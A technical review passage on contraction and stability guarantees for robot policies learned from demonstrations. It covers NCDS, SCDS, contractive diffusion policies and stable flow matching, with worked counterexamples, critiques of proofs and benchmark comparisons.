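*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states that a contracting field that does not depend on time has exactly one equilibrium, and that every trajectory converges to it exponentially. The gap between a trajectory and a copy of itself that starts a moment ahead is roughly the robot's speed times that moment. Contraction shrinks this gap exponentially, so the speed also shrinks exponentially and the robot comes to rest.

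A field can have a globally asymptotically stable goal without being contracting. Under $dx/dt=-x^3$, the goal $x=0$ is globally asymptotically stable, and a robot that starts at 1 is at $1/\sqrt{1+2t}$ after time $t$. This approach is slower than any exponential, so the field is not contracting.

Trajectories can move apart even when they approach the goal quickly. Suppose the hand's distance $r$ from the goal follows $dr/dt=-r$ while the hand circles the goal at an angular speed of $30r$. Two hands start on the same side of the goal, at distances of 1 and 1.1. Both always move closer to the goal, but the outer one circles faster, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 0.7 before it closes. The constraint in SEDS allows this kind of motion.

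Convergence to the goal indirectly limits the gap between two robots, since they can't be further apart than the sum of their distances to the goal. *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability* (2007) uses this triangle inequality to compare the two properties. For robots that start 1 centimetre apart and each 50 centimetres from the goal, the indirect limit starts at 100 centimetres, while the limit from contraction starts at $\alpha$ centimetres.

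The difference is therefore mainly in the size of the overshoot constant $\alpha$. Davydov and Bullo (2024) point out in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* that a system with an exponentially stable equilibrium always contracts in some metric, throughout the region from which trajectories reach that equilibrium. For linear fields, contraction and stability are equivalent. In the previous section, a robot that started one unit from its goal was sent 37 units away from it by a field that is contracting, with $\alpha$ at least 37. Proving contraction without bounding $\alpha$ doesn't rule out such detours.

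Incremental input-to-state stability also limits the gap between trajectories that different inputs cause. Davydov and Bullo show that a contracting system has this property too, provided that the input's effect on the velocity is limited. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) adds that small perturbations can still drive trajectories apart in a system with only ordinary input-to-state stability. Contraction in a dynamical-system policy describes the planned motion, whereas the lower bounds for continuous actions assumed incremental stability of the robot and its surroundings.

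### What a small overshoot constant excludes

A policy with $\alpha=1$ would give the tightest guarantee, but it can reproduce few demonstrations exactly. A robot resting at the goal is also following a trajectory, so with $\alpha=1$ every other trajectory must get closer to the goal at every moment. The same restriction made SEDS less accurate on motions that first lead away from the goal.

By the argument about a trajectory and its copy, the speed must also fall throughout the motion, but people usually start from rest, speed up and slow down again. If a demonstrated hand accelerates from 5 to 50 centimetres per second in the first second, a vector field that reproduces it with $\gamma=0.5$ needs $\alpha\ge10\,e^{0.5}$, or about 16. The field cannot reproduce a demonstration that starts exactly at rest for any $\alpha$, because it would have a second equilibrium at the starting point. Researchers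 therefore often remove the first few points of each handwriting motion, so that only the goal has zero velocity. Dynamic time warping does not measure the remaining errors in speed.

### Neural contractive dynamical systems

Early methods for learning contracting policies used simple models and enforced contraction as a constraint during fitting. In *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024) instead designed a neural network that should be contracting for any values of its weights. They call the method NCDS.

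The network outputs a matrix $J_\theta(x)$ rather than a velocity. From this, NCDS forms

$$\hat J(x)=-\bigl(J_\theta(x)^\top J_\theta(x)+\epsilon I\bigr),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ a small positive number. A matrix of the form $J_\theta^\top J_\theta$ never has a negative eigenvalue, so no eigenvalue of $\hat J$ exceeds $-\epsilon$. To get a velocity, NCDS chooses an anchor point $x_0$ with velocity $\dot x_0$ and adds up the changes in velocity along the straight line from $x_0$ to $x$:

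$$f(x)=\dot x_0+\int_0^1\hat J\bigl(x_0+s(x-x_0)\bigr)(x-x_0)\,ds .$$

Training adjusts the weights and $\dot x_0$ until $f$ matches the demonstrated velocities, with no constraints on the weights. If $\hat J$ is the Jacobian of $f$, the field contracts with rate $\epsilon$ and $\alpha=1$.

That condition is a real gap in the proof. A matrix that varies with position is the Jacobian of some function only if integrating it between two points gives the same result along every path. An unrestricted network generally doesn't produce such matrices when the state has more than one dimension. Suppose the network learns

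$$\hat J(u,v)=-\begin{pmatrix}1+3v^2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the anchor is the origin, with zero velocity. The integral gives $f(u,v)=\bigl(-u(1+v^2),\,-v\bigr)$. Its true Jacobian at $(2,1)$ has $-2$ and $-4$ in the first row and $0$ and $-1$ in the second, and the symmetric part of this matrix has a positive eigenvalue. Robots that start at $(2,1)$ and $(2.1,0.9)$ first move apart. Because the anchor in this example is the goal, the distance to the goal still falls at every moment, so the robots do arrive.

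Jaffe and colleagues observe that the policy is quite limited if $\hat J$ is a true Jacobian. The formula makes $\hat J$ symmetric, and a field with a symmetric Jacobian always points straight downhill on some surface, here a bowl-shaped one, so the policy can't spiral towards the goal.

Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* that adding an asymmetric part did not improve the fit, and that the symmetric version learned the field $du/dt=-u+4v$, $dv/dt=-v$. In that field, the gap between trajectories from $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$ grows from 4 to about 6.1 before it shrinks. A policy that reproduces both trajectories can't be contracting with $\alpha=1$, so either the fit or the guarantee must have been inexact.

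In practice, NCDS seems to contract well. When Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues started five handwriting rollouts from random points close together, the average distance between them fell throughout with NCDS, but not with SEDS, Euclideanizing flows or a third stable method. The guaranteed rate is low, however. On a grid of positions in the extended study, the slowest contraction was about 0.01 per unit of time, at which a gap takes 69 units to halve. One variant had a slowest rate a hundred times lower, yet its rollouts reached the demonstrated area about twice as fast. This is possible because the slowest rate describes only the worst direction at the worst position.

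#### Contraction on a surface

For robots with many joints, NCDS compresses the state into a *latent space* with fewer dimensions, and the dynamics contract there. A decoder turns the latent motion back into robot motion. It pads the latent state with zeros and applies invertible layers, so different latent states never give the same robot state.

The decoded states form a surface inside the robot's full state space, and the contraction guarantee applies only on that surface. In one test, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues combined four handwriting motions into a single eight-dimensional motion and used a two-dimensional latent space, so almost any push would take the robot's state off the surface. NCDS then sends the robot to a nearby point on the surface. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this first movement may not be contracting, but note that it takes only a finite time.

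The compression helps accuracy in higher dimensions. On demonstrations with a seven-joint arm, NCDS had an average DTW distance of 1.18, compared with 2.63 for the best of three stable methods. On two-dimensional handwriting, where NCDS used no compression, it did worse than Euclideanizing flows (1.37 against 0.72), as one might expect if a small overshoot constant is restrictive. All these rollouts began at demonstrated starting points, so the scores measure fit to the demonstrations rather than recovery from other states.

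The comparisons also vary between studies. On eight-dimensional handwriting, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues report distances of 2.28 for NCDS and 10.22 for Euclideanizing flows, while Jaffe and colleagues report 5.04 for NCDS and 2.66 for Euclideanizing flows. The two studies normalise the distance differently. Jaffe and colleagues also trained the compression and the dynamics together because they could not fit the data with the original two-stage procedure.

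Their own method, ELCD, writes the policy as $f(x)=A(x)(x-x^*)$. The symmetric part of $A(x)$ is negative definite for any weights, and the antisymmetric part is unconstrained, so the robot can spiral toward the goal. ELCD scored 1.52 in the same test. Its basic form guarantees that the distance to the goal falls exponentially, and a theorem then implies that some contraction metric exists on every bounded region. The circling hands above follow a field of this form. A small gap between them can grow about 7.5-fold when they start near a distance of 1 from the goal and about 75-fold near a distance of 10, so no single $\alpha$ holds over the whole plane.

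### SCDS: contraction in a hidden state

Abyaneh and colleagues call their method SCDS (State-only Contractive Dynamical Systems). They usually make the latent space larger than the robot's state space, with 32 to 64 dimensions even for handwriting in the plane. A rollout has four steps:

1. The policy converts the robot's starting state $y_0$ into a latent state $z(0)$.
2. The latent state evolves under a contracting system.
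3. A matrix $P$ projects $z(t)$ down to the dimension of the robot's state.
4. Between four and ten invertible layers bend the result into the planned state $\hat y(t)$.

The contracting system is a *recurrent equilibrium network*. It combines a linear system with a layer of nonlinear units:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=Az+B\,\sigma(v),\qquad v=Cz+D\,\sigma(v).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function whose slope stays between 0 and 1. The second equation has $v$ on both sides because the units feed into each other. Training adjusts unrestricted weights, and a formula turns these into matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ for which $v$ has a unique solution and the latent state contracts at the chosen rate $\gamma$. Like NCDS, the formula builds positive definite matrices as $X^\top X+\epsilon I$. It doesn't require integrating a learned Jacobian, so it avoids the gap in the NCDS proof.

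Most dynamical-system policies fit the demonstrated velocities point by point, so small velocity errors can add up over a rollout. SCDS instead generates complete rollouts during training, compares their paths with the demonstrations using soft-DTW, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It needs no velocity data, but training on a handwriting motion takes about 30 minutes, compared with one minute for behaviour cloning.

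The hidden dimensions let a motion start from rest, because the latent state can be moving while the planned hand position stands still. They also let two rollouts pass through the same position in different directions. But the planned position alone no longer determines where the robot goes next.

After a push, it matters that the proof covers only a rollout that keeps its latent state from the start. A robot that computes a new latent state from its measured position at every step is running a different system. For example, suppose the latent state follows $dz_1/dt=z_1-4z_2$ and $dz_2/dt=2z_1-3z_2$, the planned position is $z_1$, and $z_2$ starts at zero. This system contracts, and a rollout from position 1 spirals in to zero. But if the robot resets $z_2$ to zero at every moment, its position follows $dz_1/dt=z_1$ and grows without limit.

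#### The missing constant

Abyaneh and colleagues claim that the planned states contract at the same rate $\gamma$ as the latent ones, but with a new constant $\alpha$, which their appendix works out for the projection $P$. The correct extra factor in $\alpha$ is the most that $P$ stretches the latent starting states divided by the least. The printed factor squares the denominator, apparently by mistake.

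The appendix gives no constant for the invertible layers. It cites an earlier result that invertible maps preserve contraction and adds that $\gamma$ stays the same. However, $\alpha$ can increase by a factor of up to 4 if a layer stretches some distances to twice their length and shrinks others to half. Four such layers could multiply $\alpha$ by 256 and ten by about a million, although these are worst cases and a trained policy may stay far below them.

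There may not even be a single finite $\alpha$ that holds over the whole space. SCDS uses the same kind of invertible layer as Euclideanizing flows. One such layer, $(w_1,w_2)\mapsto(w_1,\;w_2e^{w_1})$, can be applied to the contracting system $dw/dt=-w$. When rollouts then start with a first coordinate of $-5$, a small gap in the second coordinate grows about 11-fold before it shrinks. From $-10$, it grows about 810-fold. A finite $\alpha$ exists on any bounded region, but nothing in the training objective keeps it small.

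SCDS doesn't strictly need these layers. Removing them raised its squared error on handwriting motions begun from demonstrated starting points from 0.02 to 0.43, but using a larger recurrent network then reduced the error to 0.01. Abyaneh and colleagues keep the layers because the larger network is much slower to train.

### The loss bound

The size of $\alpha$ matters because Abyaneh and colleagues use it to bound the error from a new starting point $\hat y_0$. Let there be $M$ demonstrations of $H$ points each, and let $y^m$ be demonstration $m$ and $\hat y^m$ the policy's rollout from the same start. Write $\ell$ for the mean squared error between two trajectories. The loss $L$ averages the new rollout's error over all demonstrations, with weights $\lambda_m$ that favour those starting nearby. The theorem is

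$$L(\hat y_0)\le\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m\,\ell(\hat y^m,y^m)+\frac{\alpha^2R^2\,(1-e^{-2\gamma})}{HM\,(1-e^{-2\gamma/H})} ,$$

where $R$ limits the sum of the distances from the new start to all the demonstrated starts. The first term measures how well the policy reproduces the demonstrations from their own starts. The second is the price of starting elsewhere.

With $R=1$, $M=5$, $H=100$ and $\gamma=2$, the second term is about 0.05 if $\alpha=1$ and 1.25 if $\alpha=5$. Time in this formula runs from 0 to 1 over the whole rollout, so with $\gamma=2$ the gap shrinks by a factor of about 7 by the end, before adding the second term. For a five-second motion, that is a contraction rate of only 0.4 per second.

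The proof mistakenly applies the triangle inequality to squared errors, for which it doesn't hold. If the demonstration is at 0, the policy's rollout from the demonstrated start is at 1, and the new rollout is at 2, then the new rollout's squared error is 4. The two terms in the bound are 1 each, so they add up to only 2. Doubling both terms makes the bound valid.

The bound also gets looser as demonstrations are added, because $R$ is the sum of the distances from the new start to each demonstrated start. If every distance is 0.2, five demonstrations give $R=1$ and two hundred give $R=40$. The second term of the bound becomes forty times larger, even though the new start is just as close to the data.

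Abyaneh and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ by sampling, which can miss the pair of trajectories that separates most, so the true $\alpha$ may be larger. Their reported figures, such as 0.49 for handwriting, are therefore estimates and don't guarantee a bound, although the measured errors stayed below them.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, certify contraction by computing ranges that are certain to contain every value a matrix can take within a box of states, then checking the corners of those ranges. For a drone model with ten state variables, they trained a controller and a metric and verified a ten-dimensional region of contraction, all in under ten minutes. Their method needs a model of the drone's dynamics, and the guarantee covers only the verified region.

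### Recovery from nearby starting points

The main test is the one in which behaviour cloning did so badly on handwriting. It moves each demonstrated start by up to a tenth of its distance from the origin, and for handwriting Abyaneh and colleagues also tried up to a quarter. The Robomimic figures average four tasks and use the 14-dimensional joint state. All numbers are mean squared errors:

| Policy | Handwriting, demonstrated starts | Handwriting, within a tenth | Handwriting, within a quarter | Robomimic, demonstrated starts | Robomimic, within a tenth |
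|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.04 | 8.63 | 13.81 | 1.75 | 44.98 |
| SNDS | 0.02 | 2.73 | 4.64 | 2.42 | 6.88 |
| Euclideanizing flows | 0.03 | 1.78 | 2.67 | 3.30 | 11.10 |
| SCDS | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1.68 | 2.68 |

The four policies were almost equally good at handwriting from the demonstrated starts. But from new starts nearby, SCDS's error was less than a fifth of the better stable method's and about a twenty-seventh of behaviour cloning's. Both stable methods also did far better than cloning, so stability alone helped a great deal.

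These departures are modest. A handwriting motion that starts 40 centimetres from its goal would begin at most 4 centimetres from the demonstrated start in the main test and 10 in the wider one. Every test moves the start once and does not disturb the robot again. In simulation, the Robomimic Lift policy brought a robot arm back towards the demonstrations from 50 new starts, but the test again measured distance from the demonstrated motion, not whether the arm lifted the cube.

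It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from contraction, because SCDS also differs from the other methods in training on whole rollouts and using a large latent space. Abyaneh and colleagues partly separated these factors by replacing the contracting network with an ordinary recurrent one. In two example tasks, some rollouts from new starting states then diverged, whereas all of the contracting version's rollouts converged. The researchers could not compare SCDS with NCDS because the NCDS developers had not released an official implementation.

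### Two valid routes

Suppose two demonstrations start 2 centimetres apart, and after two seconds they are 30 centimetres apart, because one passes to the left of a post and the other to the right. Both are good demonstrations. A contracting policy that reproduces both must satisfy

$$30\le\alpha\,e^{-2\gamma}\cdot2 ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\ge15\,e^{2\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.5$ per second, $\alpha$ must be at least 40.8, and at $\gamma=2$ it must be at least 819. Faster contraction makes the problem worse because the same separation must occur against a stronger pull.

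If the policy has $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, its two rollouts are at most 0.74 centimetres apart after two seconds. The policy could follow one demonstration closely and miss the other by about 29 centimetres, or pass between the two and miss each by nearly 15. Passing between them halves the sum of squared errors, so the best-fitting policy runs into the post.

A large $\alpha$ allows both routes, but some starts between the two demonstrations still lead into the post. The planned motion changes continuously with the starting point, and every trajectory ends at the goal, so as the start moves from one demonstration to the other, the path must sweep across the post from left to right. If the post is 10 centimetres wide and all the rollouts reach it after two seconds, the smallest permitted $\alpha$ at $\gamma=0.5$ lets gaps grow at most 15-fold by then. The starts that lead into the post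 therefore cover at least 0.67 centimetres of the 2 centimetres between the demonstrated starts. A larger $\alpha$ can narrow this band but not remove it. Stable policies that aren't contracting have the same problem if their motion depends continuously on the start.

In the extended study, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues note that obstacles leave holes in the free space, which can rule out a continuous field that contracts everywhere, so they bend the field locally around an obstacle instead. They also let one network represent several motions by giving it an extra input, which in one example was 0 for an angular stroke and 1 for a straight line. Each value of the input has its own contracting field. For the post, one value could mean passing on the left and the other on the right, but something else has to choose the value and keep it fixed until the robot has passed.

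Demonstrations with different end points are a more extreme case, because a contracting field has only one equilibrium. The Robomimic demonstrations do not all end in the same place, and Abyaneh and colleagues note that their policy learns to contract to an average behaviour. An arm that always converges to the average motion will miss a can located elsewhere.

### Convergence to a poor rollout

Contraction makes a policy's rollouts converge on one another, and a demonstration is one of these rollouts only if the policy reproduces it exactly. Suppose a rollout from the demonstrated start closes the gripper 5 centimetres to one side of a can. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=2$ per second, a second rollout that begins 10 centimetres away is within 0.2 centimetres of the first after two seconds, so it misses the can by between 4.8 and 5.2 centimetres. A policy that contracts less might hit the can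 by luck from some starts.

This error is the first term in the loss bound. Raising $\gamma$ does not reduce it and can increase it, because faster contraction restricts the motions that the policy can represent. On a long winding motion, raising the contraction rate increased SCDS's average DTW error from 0.074 to 0.097. On the 14-dimensional Robomimic data, SCDS's squared error was 1.68 from the demonstrated starts and 2.68 from the new ones. Even if every new rollout had converged immediately to a rollout from a demonstrated start, more than half of the error would have remained.

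## Stable action sampling and stable robot motion

A contracting vector field has one velocity at each position, so something else must determine whether the robot passes a post on the left or the right. Diffusion policy and a close relative, *flow matching*, can select a side at random because they sample their actions. Several research groups have tried to make such policies stable, but "stable" can refer to either the process that samples the actions or the robot's motion.

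### One action, two kinds of time

To choose an action in state $x$, a flow-matching policy draws a random starting value $a(0)$ from a normal distribution and moves it along

$$\frac{da}{d\tau}=u(a,\tau;x)$$

from $\tau=0$ to $\tau=1$. The robot then carries out $a(1)$. The variable $\tau$ is an artificial time with no connection to the robot's clock, and $x$ stays fixed while it runs. Training picks a recorded action $a^*$, a random start $a_0$ and a random point on the straight line between them, and fits $u$ at that point to $a^*-a_0$. Diffusion policy works in a similar way.

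Suppose half of the recorded actions in some state are $-1$ and half are $+1$. Regression returns their average, 0, which nobody demonstrated. An accurately trained flow carries negative starting values to $-1$ and positive ones to $+1$. But this ability to reproduce both actions may not be the main reason flow policies do well. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compares them with regression on 28 benchmarks and attributes most of their advantage to the combination of noise injected in training and supervision of the intermediate steps.

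A robot that makes 100 decisions runs this sampler 100 times, and $\tau$ restarts at zero each time. *Sampler stability* concerns whether different random starts for $a$ lead to suitable actions as artificial time advances, with $x$ held fixed. *Motion stability* concerns how $x$ behaves in real time, which is what Lyapunov functions and contraction guaranteed in the dynamical-system policies above.

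*Stable Autonomous Flow Matching* (Sprague, Elofsson and Azizpour, 2024) provides only sampler stability. Ordinary flow matching trains $u$ only up to $\tau=1$, and a sample that keeps moving after that can leave the data again. Sprague et al. replaced the clock with an extra variable that settles at 1, and trained on a field that pulls each sample towards a data point and vanishes there. They had in mind data such as molecular shapes, where each example is physically at rest. Their network moves samples downhill on a learned energy, so the samples settle where the energy is flat. They note that this form alone does not ensure that those places coincide with the data, so training has to achieve that.

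*Fast and Robust Visuomotor Riemannian Flow Matching Policy* (2024) built this sampler into a robot policy. *Lyapunov Guidance* (2026) also aims to stabilise generative flows.

### A perfect sampler and a robot that leaves

The robot on a line from an earlier section shows how far apart the two properties can be. Its goal is $x=0$, and every demonstration starts at $x=1$ and approaches with velocity $-x$, so the recorded velocities lie between $-1$ and 0. Let the sampler follow

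$$\frac{da}{d\tau}=-10\,\bigl(a-a^*(x)\bigr),\qquad a^*(x)=-\min(|x|,1).$$

In every state, the gap between two random starts shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 by $\tau=1$, so the sampler practically always returns the velocity $a^*(x)$. This velocity matches the demonstrations exactly for $x$ between 0 and 1 and lies within the recorded range elsewhere.

Now someone pushes the robot past the goal to $x=-0.5$. The sampler returns a velocity of $-0.5$, and the robot moves away from the goal. It passes $-1$ after 0.7 seconds and reaches about $-5.3$ after five. An overshoot of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about nine seconds. The sampler converges at every step, but to velocities demonstrated on the other side of the goal, where they were correct.

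Real diffusion policies can behave in a similar way. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, with the cup in a different place each time. They compared its action sequences with the recorded ones, using a score that is 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a path halfway between the two nearest recordings. The score stayed close to 1 even when they showed the policy pictures of a cat or a dog. With unfamiliar images, the policy mostly replayed one or two recorded sequences. He, Liu and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't mean the action was right.

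The sampler can therefore converge even when the robot is in an unfamiliar state. He et al. also built a policy that finds the training image closest to the current one and replays the actions recorded with it. That policy can at least raise a warning when even the closest training image differs too much from the current one.

### Contraction while an action forms

*Contractive Diffusion Policies* (CDP; Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026) applies contraction to the sampler. CDP is meant to make two actions that start from different noise in the same state approach each other as the noise is removed. SCDS, which some of the same researchers developed, instead contracts the planned motion over real time.

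Let $r$ run from 0 for a clean action to 1 for pure noise. The sampler follows

$$\frac{da}{dr}=f(r)\,a+h(r)\,\epsilon_\theta(a,x,r)$$

backwards, from $r=1$ to $r=0$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in $a$, while the noise schedule fixes $f<0$ and $h>0$. Training can therefore influence contraction only through $J$, the symmetric part of the matrix that describes how $\epsilon_\theta$ changes with $a$. CDP minimises

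$$\text{noise-prediction error}+\gamma\,\lVert J+\beta I\rVert ,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty pulls all eigenvalues of $J$ towards $-0.1$. Another version penalises only the largest eigenvalue, which it estimates in three or four rounds of multiplying a vector by $J$. The weight $\gamma$ must not be too large, or separate groups of actions could merge into one.

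#### The direction of the theorem

According to the accompanying theorem, the sampling equation is contractive exactly when the largest eigenvalue of $J$ is below $-f/h$. But this condition makes two values of $a$ approach each other as $r$ increases and noise is added, whereas the sampler runs in the direction of decreasing $r$.

A case where the correct noise estimate is known confirms the problem. Suppose all demonstrations use the same action $a^*$ in some state. A noisy action is $a=\alpha a^*+\sigma\cdot\text{noise}$, where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ depend on $r$, so the correct noise estimate is $(a-\alpha a^*)/\sigma$, which has slope $1/\sigma$ in $a$. With this estimate, the sampler takes every starting point to $a^*$, which is the strongest contraction possible. For the type of schedule that Abyaneh and colleagues use, $-f/h$ equals $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.5$, the theorem therefore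 requires a slope below 0.5, but the correct slope is 2. For sampling to contract, every eigenvalue of $J$ must instead be above $-f/h$.

Tang and Zhao (*Contractive Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, 2024) had already pointed out that the usual schedules contract while noise is added, whereas a contracting sampler needs a schedule that expands during that stage. They changed the schedule rather than the training loss. They proved that this keeps the effect of network errors bounded however long the sampler runs, though the sampler's random starting points may match the required distribution less well.

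CDP's penalty may still help for another reason, since limiting slopes makes a network smoother. In two-dimensional toy examples, Abyaneh and colleagues found that the penalty concentrated samples around each group of actions. Their experiments are therefore evidence about the penalty, but they aren't evidence that contraction explains its benefits.

#### Results with full and reduced data

On eight Robomimic datasets, four with low-dimensional states and four with images, adding the penalty to the diffusion cloning method that CDP builds on raised the average success rate from 64% to 78%. Most of this gain came from the harder tasks. On low-dimensional Transport, the rate rose from 13% to 48%, while on low-dimensional Square it stayed about the same. With a stronger network, a U-Net, CDP reached 90%, compared with 88% for standard diffusion policy. Abyaneh and colleagues chose the best $\gamma$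 for each task from values between 0.001 and 100, which alone could account for the two-point difference.

In offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include rewards and may come from poor policies, CDP averaged 65.7 points over 14 datasets, compared with 61.2 for the method it extends. One kitchen dataset contributed more than a quarter of the total gain.

CDP's advantage was larger with only 10% of the training data or with noise added to the recorded actions. Both changes make the network's noise estimates less accurate, which is the situation CDP is designed for. On a real arm, CDP often did better than the unpenalised method, but each policy had only 20 attempts per task, so a single attempt changes the success rate by five percentage points.

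#### Which errors contraction can damp

If a sampler contracts at rate $\eta$ and the network's error in $da/d\tau$ never exceeds $e$, the finished action is off by at most $e/\eta$. With $e=0.1$ and $\eta=5$, the bound is 0.02. The error could reach 0.1 in a sampler that neither contracts nor expands. Contraction also reduces the effect of the random start and of the errors from taking a few large sampling steps.

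All of these errors arise within a single decision, with $x$ fixed. After a push, the sampler receives a different $x$ and converges to whatever the network has learned for that state. The penalty restricts how $\epsilon_\theta$ changes with $a$ but not with $x$, and Abyaneh and colleagues leave sensitivity to the state for future work. More accurate actions can slow a robot's drift from the demonstrated states, but they don't supply the missing correction once the robot has left them.

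### Velocities that lead to the goal

*Let the Dynamics Flow* (Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues, 2026) uses the stability of the action sampler to make the robot's motion stable. In its method, Stable Flow Matching Dynamical Systems (SFMDS), the action is the robot's desired velocity, and the sampler has to end at a velocity that lowers a Lyapunov function.

As in Euclideanizing flows, $V(x)=\lVert\psi(x)-\psi(x^*)\rVert^2$ is the squared distance to the goal $x^*$ after applying a learned map $\psi$, which here maps into a latent space. At each position, the *admissible* velocities $v$ are those with $\nabla V(x)\cdot v<0$, which make up half of all velocities. Suppose the goal is the origin, $V$ is the ordinary squared distance, and demonstrators leave the point $(1,0)$ with velocity $(-1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. Both are admissible, so the sampler can return either, whereas Euclideanizing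 flows would allow only one velocity there.

The sampler may start at an inadmissible velocity. SFMDS measures the velocity's distance from a set slightly inside the admissible half and requires this distance to shrink at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in artificial time. With $\lambda=6.9$, a velocity that starts 3 units outside the set can still end 0.003 outside it, so the safety margin must be at least that wide. The starting velocity is drawn from a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so no fixed margin covers every draw, though failures can be made extremely rare. Moving the final velocity into the set after sampling would eliminate these failures.

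The *hard* version builds this requirement into the network. When the proposed change of $a$ approaches the set too slowly, a formula adds a correction to make it fast enough. This version requires the map $\psi$ to be a diffeomorphism, and Pérez-Dattari and colleagues claim global asymptotic stability for it. The *soft* version penalises violations at randomly chosen positions and velocities during training. It allows any network for $\psi$, but its guarantee is local and holds only if the penalty has removed the violations. A second penalty keeps trajectories inside the region where the training samples lie.

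A robot's computer updates the planned position in finite steps, and a step in an allowed direction can overshoot. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues therefore also require each step to end closer to the goal in the latent space than it started.

### Convergence when the velocity is random

A guarantee for a random policy could mean only that the distance to the goal falls on average. If each step halves the distance with probability 0.8 and doubles it with probability 0.2, the average distance falls by 20% per step, but one run in five doubles its distance on the first step. SFMDS aims for a stronger guarantee, that $V$ falls whichever velocity the sampler draws.

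Pérez-Dattari and colleagues analyse a policy that randomly draws the sampler's starting value once, at the beginning of a run, then keeps it constant or changes it by a fixed rule. Each draw in effect selects one ordinary dynamical system, to which the usual Lyapunov argument applies. In most of their experiments, however, the policy makes a new draw at every step.

The argument can be extended to this case because all draws share the same $V$, which falls at every step whatever the order of the velocities. But if the draws came ever closer to the edge of the admissible set, $V$ could go from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 and so on without ever dropping below 1. A margin prevents this by requiring each step to lower $V$ by some minimum amount whenever the robot is away from the goal.

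How often the policy draws an action also affects the route. Suppose a robot heading for a post moves sideways at 10 centimetres per second, to the left or right with equal probability. If it draws one direction and keeps it for a second, it ends up 10 centimetres to one side. If it draws 100 times in that second, the movements largely cancel out and it typically ends up about 1 centimetre from the middle, still heading for the post. A trained policy may avoid this if a small movement to the left makes further movements to the left more likely. Action chunking can also help, because the robot keeps each choice for longer.

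Even with one draw kept for the whole run, some random values between those that lead left and those that lead right still lead into the post, just as some starts between the two demonstrated ones did. $V$ falls along all of these planned routes.

### Single-route and multiple-route tests

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues tested SFMDS on the handwriting data and on ten new motions in the plane, each with three to six intersecting routes. They generated 30 rollouts from each starting point of the new motions and measured two distances. *Fidelity error* is the average distance from a generated point to the nearest demonstrated one. *Coverage error* is the average distance in the other direction, and it is large when the policy leaves out a demonstrated route. PUMA, an earlier method, uses a training penalty to encourage stability but produces only one route from each start. The table gives fidelity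 and coverage errors in thousandths, and the share of runs that miss the goal comes from 900 simulated runs per trained model:

| Policy | Handwriting: DTW distance | Handwriting: missed goal | Multiple routes: fidelity error | Multiple routes: coverage error | Multiple routes: missed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching without constraints | 0.96 | 40% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 28% |
| SFMDS, soft | 1.06 | 0% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0% |
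| SFMDS, hard | 1.11 | 0% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0% |
| Euclideanizing flows, improved variant | 1.35 | 0.8% | 3.4 | 36.1 | 0.1% |
| PUMA | 0.96 | 0% | 4.0 | 51.7 | 0% |

SFMDS offers little over PUMA for single routes. For multiple routes, its main advantage is that it can cover them, which a policy with one route per start can't do. The hard version reproduces the demonstrations no more faithfully than the improved Euclideanizing flows do. In one motion, some of the hard version's rollouts left the demonstrated routes partway through and still reached the goal, as the guarantee allows.

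The soft version was more accurate than the hard one in these tests, but its guarantee is weaker. In a simulated chemical reaction whose state is described by 1,682 numbers, both versions were run from 1,024 new starting states. The soft version settled in the wrong final state in 2.3% of runs, and the hard version in none. But the hard version is slower. For motions in the plane, it produces about 17 velocities per second on a desktop graphics card, compared with about 340 for the soft version.

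Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also used the hard version on a humanoid robot that learned from 15 demonstrations to insert a cylinder into a container. To make this version fast enough, they approximated some of the matrices on which the guarantee depends. The robot succeeded from most starting poses, including some not in the demonstrations, and recovered from disturbances. The few failures occurred when the planned motion reached the limits of the arm's workspace or would have made the robot collide with itself.

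## When the guarantee carries over to the robot

The humanoid failed when its planned motion conflicted with the limits of its body, which the stability theorem does not account for. Theorems about Lyapunov functions and contraction describe a point that follows a vector field exactly. A real robot follows the field with some error and in finite steps, relies on sensor readings, and moves among objects that the field leaves out.

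### Errors in following the plan

Let the robot's actual velocity be $f(x)+w$. The error $w$ includes everything that separates the executed velocity from the planned one, such as friction or a person leaning on the arm. Suppose its size never exceeds $d$, and the field contracts with rate $\gamma$ and overshoot constant $\alpha$. A small displacement at one moment then shrinks to at most $\alpha e^{-\gamma s}$ times its size after a further time $s$. Adding up the effects of all past errors gives a limit on the gap between the robot and a rollout from the same start:

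$$\lVert x(t)-x_{\text{plan}}(t)\rVert\le\alpha d\int_0^t e^{-\gamma s}\,ds\le\frac{\alpha d}{\gamma}.$$

With an error of 0.1 metres per second, $\gamma=2$ per second and $\alpha=1$, the robot stays within 5 centimetres of the plan. The bound is tight, because an arm that follows $dx/dt=-2x$ with a steady drift of 0.1 metres per second settles exactly 5 centimetres from the goal. If $\gamma$ were 0.01 per second, the bound would be 10 metres, which is useless for a robot arm.

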